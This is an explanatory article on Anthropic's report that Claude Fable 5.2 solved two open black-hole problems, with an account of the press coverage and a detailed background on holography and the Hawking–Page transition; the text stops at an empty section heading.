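# Claude's Black Hole Results and the Tübingen Group's AI-Built Scientific Models, November 2026

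## What did Anthropic publish about black holes in November 2026, and who did the work?

A black hole is a region of space where gravity is so strong that nothing, not even light, can escape. Physicists describe gravity with Einstein's general theory of relativity and matter at the smallest scales with quantum mechanics, and they need both to describe a black hole. They have not yet found a complete theory that combines the two, called quantum gravity, but they use calculations about black holes to test candidates.

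The AI company Anthropic published *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* on 17 November 2026. It reports that the company's model Claude Fable 5.2 solved both problems. One concerns the Hawking–Page transition, the switch at a certain temperature between hot radiation and a large black hole. The other belongs to the modular bootstrap, a method for finding limits on which quantum theories of a certain kind can exist. Claude did the calculations, and Anthropic's Science team published the account.

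Claude Fable 5.2 is a language model, a program that is trained on an enormous body of writing and produces text piece by piece. Such models can now work through long technical problems. An agent is a language model that can act over many steps by running code, looking at the result and deciding what to try next.

Eleven days before the black hole post, Anthropic published a guest post by three researchers in Tübingen, Germany, about using AI to build scientific models. The two posts describe different projects by different people, but they are easy to confuse because both are about AI doing theoretical work in science and both are on Anthropic's website.

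### The posts of 6, 9 and 17 November

Anthropic published the Tübingen post first, on 6 November. *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), by Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, is about how AI is starting to change the way scientists build and interpret their models. A scientific model here is a simplified description of a process, usually in equations or code, that should reproduce what researchers measure. Roughly, in the Tübingen group's method, a language model proposes such descriptions as computer programs, and an algorithm keeps the ones that fit the data.

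The post has five parts. The first is "A three-step program", the next three cover how to constrain, build and interpret models, and the last is "Cells and scales". None of the headings refers to black holes or to gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that merging black holes produce. Anthropic filed the post under life sciences, among other topics.

Anthropic introduced Macke, Gedon and Wahl as "AI for Science grantees". According to Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026), the program began in May 2025 and gives researchers free credits for using Claude. The research projects remain the researchers' own. On 28 October, nine days before the Tübingen post, the company presented 20 foundations, institutions and research groups that had joined the program as partners.

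On Monday 9 November, Anthropic released two new models and made its first public claim about black holes. The ten-word claim appears in the opening of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), in a list of things the models had done in testing before their release. The list also includes large software migrations, three working electronic devices that the models designed from scratch, progress on robotics tests, and a formalization of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

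Anthropic credited the physics to "Fable and Mythos" on 9 November and to Fable alone on 17 November. These credits don't conflict, because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology so that Anthropic can offer it to everybody, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. The difference hardly matters for a problem about black holes.

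Anthropic then published a separate post on the two results on 17 November. It has an introduction, a note on Claude's methods, sections on the Hawking–Page transition and the modular bootstrap, and a conclusion. Anthropic put it under the topics "Agents" and "Reasoning", while the Tübingen post is under "Research programs" and "Life sciences".

Both posts, though, carry the name of Anthropic's Science team and the topic "Discovery". When Anthropic introduced its science pages, it described both the credits it gives to outside researchers and its own staff's efforts to improve the models' scientific abilities. The team's name on a post therefore does not show who did the research. The Tübingen post has three named grantees as its authors, while the work in the black hole post is Claude's.

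### A preprint of 7 November

On 11 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026) drew attention to a preprint, a paper made public before journal review. The preprint's first version is dated 7 November, two days before the release of the models and one day after the Tübingen post. It contains the calculation on the phase transition, the first of the two problems. According to EconoTimes, a physicist checked several known cases, and a second Claude calculation reached the same result by another method.

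EconoTimes noticed that the preprint identifies the system that did the calculation only as an internal Claude research model, without a version number, whereas Anthropic credits Claude Fable 5.2. The difference probably doesn't matter much. Anthropic said the work took place during testing before release, and Fable 5.2 had not yet been released or publicly named on 7 November, so "internal research model" is roughly the description one would expect in a paper from that week. This explanation is an inference, however. The preprint alone is also compatible with some other internal version of Claude, and Anthropic's statement is the only basis for identifying the model as Fable 5.2. In either case Claude did the calculation, and the uncertainty about the version does not suggest that the Tübingen group was involved.

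### Gizmodo and the rest of the press

Many readers will have learned of the release from the technology site Gizmodo, which covered it on the afternoon of 9 November (Dellinger, 2026). The headline, *Anthropic's [sic] Says Its New AI Model Can Solve Black Hole Mysteries*, continues with "What Could Go Wrong?", and the line below it is a suggestion to send the model into a black hole and see what happens.

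Dellinger reported in a three-sentence paragraph that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Dellinger, the company counted them among its most capable models, with gains in coding, reasoning and vision, and claimed they had solved "multiple black hole physics problems", designed working electronic devices and formalized a proof. There is also a note in italics that the story was breaking and that more details would follow. The version of 9 November has the same publication and last-modified times, to the second, so nobody had added any details by then.

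Dellinger did not name the problems, describe a method or mention any checks, so a reader cannot judge the claim. Dellinger also wrote "multiple" where Anthropic had written "two", and mistakenly described the mathematics item as a proof for a "longstanding unsolved math problem". Anthropic's example was the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, which is a large job but different from solving an open problem. Gizmodo's sentence does not distinguish between the two, so the black hole results, which did concern open problems, look like the same kind of achievement as the formalization.

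Dellinger wrote eight days before the full post appeared. The short text reported a product release in which black holes were one item on a list, and it is accurate on that point. The item is unrelated to the Tübingen post, and Dellinger did not mention Tübingen or its researchers.

Other early coverage also used the black holes to announce a new product. Less than eight hours after Gizmodo, the Russian state broadcaster RT's Spanish-language service published *Las IA de Anthropic resuelven problemas de agujeros negros* (2026). In the headline, RT reported that Anthropic's AIs had solved previously unsolved black hole problems, but the summary below it is about technical tasks and faster answers.

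The EconoTimes report, published a day later and within two days of the release, is the exception among the early reports. Its writer had consulted the preprint, and the report states which question the calculation answers, gives the resulting number and describes the checks. It covers only one of the two results and does not mention the modular bootstrap.

After 17 November, journalists could use Anthropic's own explanation, and the coverage became more specific, though not more complete. Two days after the post, Reed (2026) recounted the history of the Hawking–Page problem in *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two black-hole problems*, written for the news site El-Balad. Stephen Hawking and Don Page showed in 1983 that the switch to a black hole is abrupt, and in 2003 a group of physicists set out a related calculation that nobody then finished. Reed also described how Claude worked as a small research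 group of copies of itself, and reported that it did almost every piece of the calculation independently. Gizmodo's item included none of this. Reed's headline mentions two problems, but the article explains only one, and EconoTimes did not explain the second result either.

Reed considers the practical takeaway "narrower than the headlines": one old question now has a finished calculation. That fairly describes the Hawking–Page result and corrects the idea that an AI has been solving the mysteries of black holes in general.

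In Germany, Dobler (2026) covered the story in the web magazine Dr. Web on 20 November, under the title *Claude löst zwei offene Probleme zu Schwarzen Löchern*. In the introduction, Dobler offers an account of how the agents worked and lessons for companies. By then, interest had shifted from the product to how the work was done, but hardly to the physics.

### Solving a problem in a theory and modeling data

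The word "model" adds to the confusion between the two projects. Claude is a language model, Macke, Gedon and Wahl write about scientific models, and a headline about AI and black holes may well make readers picture a computer simulating one. As EconoTimes noted, Claude's work concerns theoretical physics, not observations of astronomical events. Claude had no telescope data to explain and no simulated black hole to study.

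A theorist who works on a problem like the Hawking–Page transition starts from a theory with exact rules and works out what follows from them. The rules already determine the answer, just as the thousandth digit of pi had its value before anyone calculated it. The obstacle is the length or difficulty of the calculation. The modular bootstrap is an especially clean example. *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics* (2026), an October paper in the same field, calls it "a paragon of well-definedness". Its central question is how large the gap can be between the lowest energy level of a certain kind of quantum theory and the next level that counts as new. In principle, calculation alone can answer that question.

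Someone who models data starts instead with measurements. Suppose a detector has picked up gravitational waves from two merging black holes, and a researcher wants to know how heavy the black holes were. She can write a simulator, a program that takes two masses and produces the signal they would give, then run it for many pairs of masses and see which signals resemble the noisy recording. Several pairs will usually fit about equally well, so the result is a range of masses, some more probable than others, and it can change with a better recording or a better simulator. The Tübingen post, which has parts on constraining, building and interpreting models, is about this kind of work.

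The two kinds of work can also go wrong in different ways. A model of data may be mathematically correct and still be false because the simulator leaves out something that happens in nature. More measurements can expose that. A calculation within a theory goes wrong through a dropped term, a bad approximation or a faulty argument, and these errors can be found by redoing the calculation another way or testing it on cases with a known answer. The checks that EconoTimes found in the preprint are of this second type, and astronomical observations could not have provided better ones.

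An observatory is also unlikely to help soon, because the effects are so faint. In an introduction to the quantum mechanics of black holes for a broad physics audience, the physicist Harlow (2023) warned that this is "not an experimental subject" and does not seem likely to become one in the near future. Hawking predicted that black holes give off radiation, but for a black hole with the mass of the sun, that radiation would have a temperature of about sixty billionths of a degree above absolute zero. The microwave glow left over from the early universe, which fills all of space, is at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and would drown it out.

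Theorists in this field therefore make progress mainly by calculation, often in imaginary universes simpler than ours. Claude's two problems concern black holes in such universes. A correct answer is a fact about the theory, and it is relevant to the black holes astronomers observe only to the extent that the theory is.

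## How can a theory without gravity describe a black hole?

Anthropic presents both of the problems Claude worked on as part of the search for a theory of quantum gravity, but Claude's calculations concern quantum theories without gravity. Physicists have strong reasons to think that some theories of this kind are equivalent to theories with gravity and black holes. The argument begins with the discovery in the 1970s that black holes have a temperature and an entropy.

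### Temperature and entropy

An object's entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we can see from outside. It equals Boltzmann's constant times the natural logarithm of that number. A cup of hot tea has high entropy because its molecules can move in countless ways without changing how the tea looks or how warm it is. According to the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never decreases.

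In the early 1970s Jacob Bekenstein, then a doctoral student at Princeton, asked what happens to this law when the tea falls into a black hole. Once a black hole has settled down, an outsider can measure only its mass, rotation and electric charge, so the tea's entropy seems to vanish. Bekenstein proposed that the black hole has entropy proportional to the area of its horizon, the surface that nothing can cross from the inside. Hawking had already shown that in Einstein's theory the total area of all horizons never shrinks, just as total entropy should never decrease.

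The proposal had an awkward consequence. Anything with both energy and entropy has a temperature, and anything with a temperature glows, but by definition nothing leaves a black hole. Hawking, who disliked the idea at first, worked out in 1974 how quantum fields behave near a horizon and found that a black hole does glow, very faintly. The calculation also settled the exact size of the entropy:

T = ħc³ / (8πGMk)

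S = kc³A / (4Għ)

Here T is the temperature of the black hole, M its mass, S its entropy and A the area of its horizon. The other letters are constants of nature. The reduced Planck constant ħ sets the scale of quantum effects, c is the speed of light, G gives the strength of gravity, and Boltzmann's constant k converts temperatures into energies.

For a black hole with the mass of the sun, 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, the first formula gives 6 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin, the sixty billionths of a degree mentioned earlier. Its horizon has a radius of 2GM/c², or just under 3 kilometers, and therefore an area of about 1.1 × 10⁸ square meters. The combination Għ/c³ is also an area, equal to 2.6 × 10⁻⁷⁰ square meters. Dividing the horizon's area by four times this amount gives an entropy of about 10⁷⁷ in units of k, compared with roughly 10⁵⁸ for the sun today.

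*Introduction to holography* (Callebaut, 2026), a set of lecture notes for master's students in Cologne, gives a short geometric derivation of the temperature. It uses a mathematical trick, multiplying time by the square root of −1. The equations for a system at a given temperature then become those of a system whose time runs around a circle, and the hotter the system, the smaller the circle. Near a black hole's horizon, this time acts like the angle around a point, and the distance from the horizon acts like the distance from that point. A paper disc lies flat only if the angle goes all the way round. If somebody cuts out a wedge and glues the edges together, the disc becomes a cone with a sharp tip. Nothing at the horizon could cause such a tip, so the circle must have exactly the length that avoids it, and this length fixes the temperature.

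Neither formula shows what the arrangements are. An entropy of 10⁷⁷ means the number of possible arrangements has more than 10⁷⁶ digits, but in general relativity a black hole has no parts to rearrange.

### Why a black hole needs a box

Hawking's temperature formula has mass in the denominator, so a black hole gets hotter as it loses energy, whereas most things cool down when they give off heat. As a result, a black hole in empty space cannot stay in balance with its surroundings for long.

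A black hole at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, would absorb as much energy as it emitted. It would have about six tenths of the mass of the moon and measure about a tenth of a millimeter across. If its mass happened to rise by one percent, its larger horizon would absorb about two percent more radiation and its lower temperature would make it emit about two percent less, so it would keep growing. If it happened to lose mass instead, it would get smaller and hotter until it evaporated.

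A box with mirrored walls would help, because the black hole could then grow only by using up the radiation in the box, which would cool as a result. Anti-de Sitter space has the same effect without walls. It is the emptiest solution of Einstein's equations when empty space has negative energy, with the same negative curvature everywhere. The circumference of a circle grows in proportion to its radius on a flat sheet and more slowly on a globe. In a negatively curved space it grows faster, and exponentially for large circles. Callebaut illustrates this with a print by M. C. Escher in which fish get smaller towards the edge of a disc, although they are all the same size when measured within the curved space.

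The edge is infinitely far away, but a flash of light from the center reaches it in a finite time, as measured by a clock at the center. If the anti-de Sitter length ℓ, which sets how strongly the space curves, is one light-year, the flash reflects off the edge and returns after about 3.14 years. A ball thrown from the center never reaches the edge, but it falls back after the same 3.14 years however hard it is thrown. Callebaut writes that the space "acts like a box that confines particles". This is true of light only if the edge reflects it. Theorists have to specify what happens at the edge, and they usually choose reflection.

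The box changes the temperature of black holes as well. Callebaut works in a version of anti-de Sitter space with five dimensions, four of space and one of time, and with units in which ħ, c and k equal 1. A black hole with a horizon of radius r then has the temperature

T = (2r² + ℓ²) / (2πℓ²r)

With ℓ set to 1, a black hole of radius 0.1 has a temperature of 1.62. The temperature falls to a minimum of 0.45 at a radius of 0.71, then rises to 1.62 again at a radius of 5. Two black holes are therefore possible at that temperature. Curvature barely affects the small one, which is as unstable as a black hole in empty space. The large one gets hotter as it grows, so after absorbing extra energy it radiates more and returns to its former size. It can stay in balance with its own radiation indefinitely, so physicists can treat it like any other warm object.

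### The partition function

Physicists most want to know a warm object's partition function, Z. Each state the object can be in has the weight e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the state, and Z is the sum of these weights. States with energies much higher than kT add almost nothing to the sum.

The simplest example is a system with only two states, one with energy zero and one with energy ε. Its partition function is Z = 1 + e^(−ε/kT), and the chance of finding it in the upper state is e^(−ε/kT)/Z.

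| kT | Z | Chance of the upper state | Entropy in units of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε/5 | 1.007 | 0.7% | 0.04 |
| ε | 1.37 | 27% | 0.58 |
| 10ε | 1.90 | 48% | 0.69 |

Z rises from 1 towards 2, so it is a rough count of the states accessible at a given temperature. The entropy and the average energy both follow from it.

If there are a thousand states at the upper energy, the partition function becomes 1 + 1000e^(−ε/kT). At kT = ε/10 the system still spends only 4 percent of its time in the upper states, but at twice that temperature it spends 87 percent there. A large black hole is an extreme case of this. It has a lot of energy, but it also has so many states that above a certain temperature it becomes far more likely than radiation alone. This change is called the Hawking–Page transition.

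With gravity, nobody can list the states of a black hole, because they are unknown. Physicists instead use a sum over all the shapes that spacetime could take. In most cases they cannot evaluate this sum either, so they approximate it by the single shape that contributes most, which is a solution of Einstein's equations. They can then calculate the black hole's entropy without knowing its states.

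### Holographic duality

The entropy formula gives a clue about where to look for the states. Doubling the volume of a gas at the same temperature and density doubles its entropy. A black hole's entropy is instead proportional to its surface area, as if the surface could record everything inside. According to *Line defects in conformal field theory* (2024), the holographic principle grew out of this work on black holes. Under this principle, a theory without gravity, in fewer dimensions, can fully describe a theory with gravity.

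Juan Maldacena found the first concrete example in 1997. It matches a theory of gravity in anti-de Sitter space with a conformal field theory on the boundary of that space, which has one dimension fewer. A quantum field theory describes particles as disturbances in fields that fill space, and a conformal one looks the same at every length scale. It can't have particles with mass, because a mass would single out a particular length. The same symmetry determines how disturbances at two points are connected. If doubling the distance between the points makes the connection four times weaker, it does so whether they start a millimeter or a light-year apart.

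What the duality equates is the two partition functions:

Z(gravity in anti-de Sitter space) = Z(field theory on the boundary)

Steven Gubser, Igor Klebanov, Alexander Polyakov and Edward Witten gave the rule this form in 1998. Fixing the value of a field at the edge of the gravitational space corresponds to applying an outside influence to the field theory, and both descriptions must give the same response. Temperatures and energies also match. In the gravitational description, a hot state of the field theory is a large black hole with the same temperature, and the states that make up the black hole's entropy are the ordinary quantum states of the hot fields.

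The difference in dimensions is then no longer puzzling, at least for the entropy. In a space with four dimensions, the surface of a black hole has three, the same number as the space of the boundary theory. The "area" of the horizon is therefore an ordinary volume on the boundary, and the entropy of the hot fields grows with volume, as it does for a gas. The extra dimension corresponds to the size of a configuration of the fields. Callebaut explains that an object near the edge of anti-de Sitter space corresponds to a small configuration, and an object deeper inside to a larger one.

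Maldacena's statement is a conjecture, supported by many agreements between the gravity theory and the field theory. The most basic is that anti-de Sitter space has the same symmetries as a conformal field theory with one dimension fewer. Callebaut also uses gravity to calculate how the connection between two points on the boundary weakens with distance, and obtains the formula that the symmetry of the field theory requires.

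### Strong and weak coupling

*AdS/CFT Duality User Guide* (2014) attributes the difficulty of seeing that a theory with gravity and one without it can be the same to the coupling, the strength with which the fields act on each other. When one side of the duality is simple, the other is hard, so the two never look alike in the cases physicists can calculate easily.

In Maldacena's example the field theory is N = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a distant relative of the theory of the strong force, which binds quarks into protons. In the theory of the strong force, quarks come in three varieties called colors, and eight kinds of gluon carry the force between them. Super-Yang–Mills theory has an adjustable number of colors, also written N, and roughly N² kinds of gluon, along with partner particles. The "4" in its name is the number of supersymmetries, not colors. Supersymmetries link the kinds of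 particle that carry forces with the kinds that make up matter. The gravity side is string theory, which replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings, in five-dimensional anti-de Sitter space combined with a five-dimensional sphere.

The 't Hooft coupling λ, which is the square of the basic coupling multiplied by the number of colors, measures the strength of the interaction. *String theory and quark-gluon plasma* identifies the black hole with the field theory at large λ, because the strings are then short compared with ℓ, the distance over which space curves. In this example, ℓ divided by the string length is the fourth root of λ. At λ = 10,000, ℓ is ten times the string length, so the strings behave like points and Einstein's equations are a good approximation. At λ = 1, the two lengths are equal and Einstein's equations no longer apply. The equations also require a large number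 of colors, which keeps the quantum fluctuations of spacetime small.

The field theory, by contrast, is easiest when λ is small. One starts with fields that do not interact and adds corrections in powers of λ. With λ = 0.01, the successive powers are 0.01, 0.0001 and so on, so a few terms give an accurate answer. With λ = 10, they are 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the method is useless. A weakly coupled calculation is therefore feasible, though often very long, but the corresponding gravitational theory describes long strings in a tightly curved space, where it is no longer clear what a horizon is.

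Weak-coupling results are a better guide to ordinary black holes for some quantities than for others. Entropy is an encouraging case. In 1996 Gubser, Klebanov and Amanda Peet compared the entropy of the relevant kind of black hole with that of the hot fields without interactions. Both grow in the same way with the temperature and the number of colors, but the black hole has three quarters of the entropy of the free fields. Other properties, such as whether a transition is abrupt or gradual, could in principle change between weak and strong coupling. Claude's calculation on the phase transition is at weak coupling, so its result may not carry over to strong coupling.

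### Black holes from a theory on a circle

The modular bootstrap concerns two-dimensional conformal field theories, which have one dimension of space, here a circle, and one of time. The main number in these theories is the central charge c, which roughly measures how many independent fields there are. The corresponding theories of gravity are set in three-dimensional anti-de Sitter space, where a black hole is a disc and its horizon is a circle. In 1986, more than a decade before Maldacena's conjecture, J. David Brown and Marc Henneaux found that the symmetries at the edge of this space are those of a two-dimensional conformal field theory with c = 3ℓ/2G. Here ℓ is the space's radius of curvature and G is Newton's constant, so a large central charge means weak gravity.

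In this setting one can count the states of a black hole. *Black holes from CFT* (Kraus, Sivaramakrishnan and Snively, 2017) reviews an argument by Thomas Hartman, Christoph Keller and Bogdan Stoica. The argument assumes a large central charge c, not too many low-energy states, and modular invariance, which is a symmetry between high and low temperatures. These assumptions alone imply that the theory has the same thermal behavior as gravity in three dimensions, including black holes. At energies E above c/12, the number of states is roughly e^(2π√(cE/3)).

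If c = 1,200 and E = 400, in units where ℓ is 1, the exponent, which is the entropy, is 2π × 400, or about 2,513. This number comes from counting the states of fields on a circle, without gravity. On the gravity side, c = 1,200 means that G is 1/800, and a black hole without rotation and with energy 400 has a horizon of radius 2. Dividing the horizon's circumference, 12.57, by 4G, as the Bekenstein-Hawking formula requires, also gives 2,513. Andrew Strominger first pointed out this agreement in 1997, and it holds for every energy in the range.

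Kraus and colleagues extended the match beyond counting. They made some further assumptions about how the light particles in the theory interact, and studied how the hot field theory responds to a small disturbance. It responds as a black hole would, up to differences that shrink exponentially as c grows. However, these responses are averages over a great many states. Physicists disagree about whether a single state looks like the smooth black hole of Einstein's theory or whether that picture appears only after averaging.

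### Our universe is not anti-de Sitter space

Astronomers discovered in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a small positive energy, but anti-de Sitter space requires a negative one. As matter thins out, our universe should come to resemble de Sitter space, which has constant positive curvature. De Sitter space has no distant edge where physicists could place a field theory. Some have proposed putting the theory in the infinite future instead, but that version is much less well understood.

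Physicists study anti-de Sitter space anyway because some questions about black holes do not depend on what the universe looks like far away. One is whether a black hole destroys information. Hawking argued in 1976 that it does, because the radiation depends only on the black hole's mass, charge and rotation, so once it has evaporated nobody could work out what fell in. That would break a basic rule of quantum mechanics, that any process can in principle be traced backwards. The field theory on the boundary obeys this rule. If the duality is correct, so does a small black hole that evaporates in anti-de Sitter space, as Witten remarked early on. A black hole much smaller than ℓ is nearly the same as one in ordinary space, so this is a strong argument that information survives, although it does not show how the information gets out.

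Physicists also use the duality in the opposite direction, to study matter that interacts too strongly for the usual methods. When they smash heavy nuclei together, the quarks and gluons briefly form a hot fluid. A black hole calculation for a similar fluid in N = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory gives a very low ratio of viscosity to entropy, and measurements of the real fluid are close to that value. The agreement is only approximate evidence. *Introduction to AdS-CFT* (2007) cautions that the supersymmetric theory is quite far from the theory of the real strong force, and the calculations start from an infinite number of colors instead of the actual three.

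## What was the Hawking–Page problem, and what did Claude calculate?

Hawking and Page used Einstein's equations to derive the abrupt switch between hot radiation and a large black hole. By holographic duality, those equations correspond to a strongly coupled field theory. For decades nobody knew whether the matching switch is also abrupt when the field theory is weakly coupled. Claude calculated the coefficient that decides this, and its sign means the switch is abrupt.

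### The transition in gravity

A system that exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T settles into the state with the lowest free energy,

F = E − TS

where E is the energy of the state and S its entropy. A state with a lot of energy can still have a low free energy if it has enough entropy, and entropy counts for more at higher temperatures. The free energy contains the same information as the partition function, because F = −T ln Z in units where k is 1.

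For a black hole with a horizon of radius r in five-dimensional anti-de Sitter space, the temperature formula given earlier splits into two terms:

T = r/(πℓ²) + 1/(2πr)

One term grows with the radius and the other shrinks. The temperature is lowest where they are equal, at r = ℓ/√2, and its value there is exactly √2/(πℓ). No black hole can be in thermal balance with colder surroundings.

The horizon is a three-dimensional surface with area 2π²r³, so the entropy is π²r³/(2G). To find the energy, imagine building up the black hole from nothing by feeding it heat. Each small increase in entropy costs an energy of T times that increase, and the total is

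E = 3πr²(ℓ² + r²) / (8Gℓ²)

Subtracting TS leaves

F = πr²(ℓ² − r²) / (8Gℓ²)

The free energy of radiation without a black hole is close to zero by comparison, because it lacks the factor 1/G, which is very large when gravity is weak. A black hole has a higher free energy than radiation if r is smaller than ℓ and a lower one if r is larger. Its free energy changes sign at r = ℓ, where its temperature is the Hawking–Page temperature, 3/(2πℓ) or 0.477/ℓ.

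The table sets ℓ to 1 and gives the free energies of the small and the large black hole in units of π/(8G).

| Temperature | Radius of small black hole | Its free energy | Radius of large black hole | Its free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.450 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 0.463 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 0.477 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.515 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 1.20 | −0.63 |
| 0.716 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 2.00 | −12 |

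The small black hole always has a higher free energy than radiation, so it is never the preferred state. The large one becomes preferred at a temperature of 0.477, when its horizon radius equals ℓ.

The system cannot get there gradually because E − TS is higher at the radii in between. When the surroundings are at exactly the Hawking–Page temperature, a black hole of radius r has E − TS = 3r²(1 − r)² in the units of the table, whether or not it is in balance with them. This is zero at r = 0, where there is only radiation, and at r = 1, the radius of the large black hole. Between these two minima it rises to 0.19 at r = 0.5, the radius of the small black hole. A slightly higher temperature makes the large black hole's minimum the lower one, but it does not create any stable black holes of intermediate size.

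Water behaves in a similar way when it boils. Liquid and steam can both exist at the boiling point, and turning the liquid into steam takes a fixed amount of heat while the temperature stays the same. Physicists call such a transition first-order. In a continuous transition, the old state changes into the new one without a jump. A heated iron magnet, for example, loses its magnetism bit by bit until none is left at 770 °C.

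The jump is very large if the number of colors N in the field theory is large. In Maldacena's example G equals πℓ³/(2N²), so the black hole that appears at the transition has an energy of 3N²/(2ℓ) and an entropy of πN². With 100 colors, the entropy is about 31,400. The height of the ridge divided by the temperature is 0.098N², or about 980 for 100 colors, so the system is roughly e^(−980) times as likely to be at the top as in one of the valleys.

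Hawking and Page worked in four dimensions, where the transition temperature is 1/(πℓ). *Black hole thermodynamics and KK photon quantum corrections* (2026) reviews that case, again comparing the free energy of empty anti-de Sitter space with that of a black hole in a bath of radiation. The two free energies cross at one temperature, and the transition is also first-order.

### Deconfinement on a sphere

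The boundary of five-dimensional anti-de Sitter space has three dimensions of space and one of time. The spatial part is a three-sphere, which is finite but has no edge, like the surface of a globe with one more dimension. The field theory on this boundary, N = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory, must have its own version of the Hawking–Page transition, and in 1998 Witten identified that version as deconfinement.

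The terms "confined" and "deconfined" come from the theory of the strong force. At everyday temperatures quarks and gluons are confined, which means they occur only in combinations whose color charges cancel, such as protons. At about two trillion degrees these combinations dissolve into a plasma in which the quarks and gluons are deconfined and move freely.

On a sphere, something like confinement occurs even if the forces between the particles are extremely weak. A colored particle is a source of field lines, just as an electric charge is, and on a sphere these lines cannot run off to infinity. They have to end on other particles, so the colors of everything on the sphere must cancel. At low temperatures there are few particles, and the number of ways to combine them into a neutral group hardly depends on the number of colors, N. The entropy is therefore nearly independent of N, as it is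 for radiation in anti-de Sitter space. At high temperatures there are so many particles that the requirement that colors cancel hardly restricts them. Roughly N² kinds of gluon then contribute separately, and the entropy is proportional to N², as it is for the large black hole.

The sphere also matters because N = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory is conformal, so in infinite flat space it has no special temperature at which a transition could happen. A sphere of radius R sets a length scale, and the transition happens at a temperature of around 1/R. For the comparison with gravity, R equals ℓ.

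Ordinarily, a phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. Here the volume is finite, but the transition is still perfectly sharp if the number of colors is infinite, and slightly blurred otherwise.

The confined state also has a maximum temperature. The particles in a large neutral group can be ordered in many ways, so the number of states at energy E grows as e^(E/T_H), where T_H is a constant called the Hagedorn temperature. When T is below T_H, the weights e^(−E/T) in the partition function fall faster than the number of states rises, so the sum is finite. Above T_H, the sum would be infinite. The number of string states also grows exponentially with energy, because a string can vibrate in many ways. This is one reason to expect that the confined state corresponds to a gas of strings.

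Bo Sundborg worked out the case without interactions in 1999, in *The Hagedorn Transition, Deconfinement and N=4 SYM Theory*. Even without interactions, the theory has a deconfinement transition, which occurs exactly at the Hagedorn temperature. Ekhammar (2023) gives this temperature as 1/(2 ln(2 + √3)), or about 0.380, in units of 1/R. Sundborg noted the transition's resemblance to the Hawking–Page transition, though the strings on the gravity side would have no tension.

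### A ring of N angles

In *The Hagedorn/Deconfinement Phase Transition in Weakly Coupled Large N Gauge Theories* (2003), Aharony, Marsano and colleagues reduced the thermodynamics of such theories to a much simpler problem. In a thermal calculation, time runs around a circle, and a field that goes once around it can come back with its colors rotated. N angles describe this rotation. Summing over everything else the fields can do leaves only the distribution of the N angles to find.

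The angles are like beads on a ring that repel each other with a strength independent of temperature and attract each other more strongly as temperature rises. The beads spread out evenly at low temperature and bunch together at high temperature. The number u measures this bunching as the distance between the beads' center of mass and the center of the ring, which has radius 1. It is 0 for an even spread and 1 if all the beads are in one place. It also indicates the free energy needed to add a single quark. That free energy is infinite at u = 0, so this is the confined state.

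Without interactions, the free energy near the transition has the form

f(u) = au²

for u up to ½, where f is the free energy divided by TN². At u = ½ the density of beads reaches zero at one point of the ring, and beyond that a gap opens and the formula changes. The coefficient a is 1 − z. The 1 comes from the repulsion, and z, which stands for the attraction, is the partition function of a single particle on the sphere.

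Pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains only gluons, has 6 one-gluon states with energy 2/R, 16 with energy 3/R, 30 with energy 4/R and so on. The sum of their weights, z, reaches 1 at a temperature of 0.759/R. The supersymmetric theory has more kinds of particle, and its lightest states have an energy of only 1/R, so z reaches 1 at a lower temperature, 0.380/R.

At that temperature a is zero and the free energy is flat between u = 0 and u = ½. When a becomes negative, the minimum jumps to u = ½. Formally this is a first-order transition, but no free-energy barrier separates the two states, and even a very weak interaction can turn it into a different kind of transition.

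### How one sign decides

With weak interactions the free energy gets an additional term,

f(u) = au² + bu⁴

where b is a very small number proportional to the square of the coupling λ. The coefficient a also changes a little, which shifts the transition temperature without changing the type of transition. What matters is the sign of b.

Suppose for simplicity that b is either 1 or −1. Past u = ½ the free energy also has a contribution that has nothing to do with the coupling. In a weakly coupled theory, where b is tiny, this works much like a wall, so the example allows only values of u up to ½. As the temperature rises, a falls, and the lowest point of f moves as follows:

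| a | Lowest point if b = 1 | Lowest point if b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | u = 0 | u = 0 |
| 0.26 | u = 0 | u = 0 |
| 0.24 | u = 0 | u = 0.5 |
| 0 | u = 0 | u = 0.5 |
| −0.02 | u = 0.1 | u = 0.5 |
| −0.08 | u = 0.2 | u = 0.5 |
| −0.18 | u = 0.3 | u = 0.5 |
| −0.50 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.5 |

If b is 1, the beads stay evenly spread until a falls to zero, at the Hagedorn temperature. As a falls further, they bunch together gradually, with u equal to the square root of −a/2. When u reaches ½, the gap opens in a second continuous transition. Between the two transitions, the beads are partly bunched but have no gap.

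If b is −1, the change is abrupt. At a = 0.25 the value of f at u = ½ is 0.25 × 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0, the same as at u = 0. At u = 0.35 it is 0.016, so there is now a ridge between the two states, as there is in gravity. The transition also comes while a is still positive, so the theory changes state before it reaches the Hagedorn temperature.

This way of classifying transitions goes back to the Soviet physicist Lev Landau and applies far beyond field theory. *Critical and multicritical Kasner scaling in holographic phase transitions* (2026) uses it for a different kind of transition in a holographic model. A negative fourth-order coefficient makes the change abrupt there too, and a positive sixth-order term takes the place of the wall.

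### The unfinished calculation

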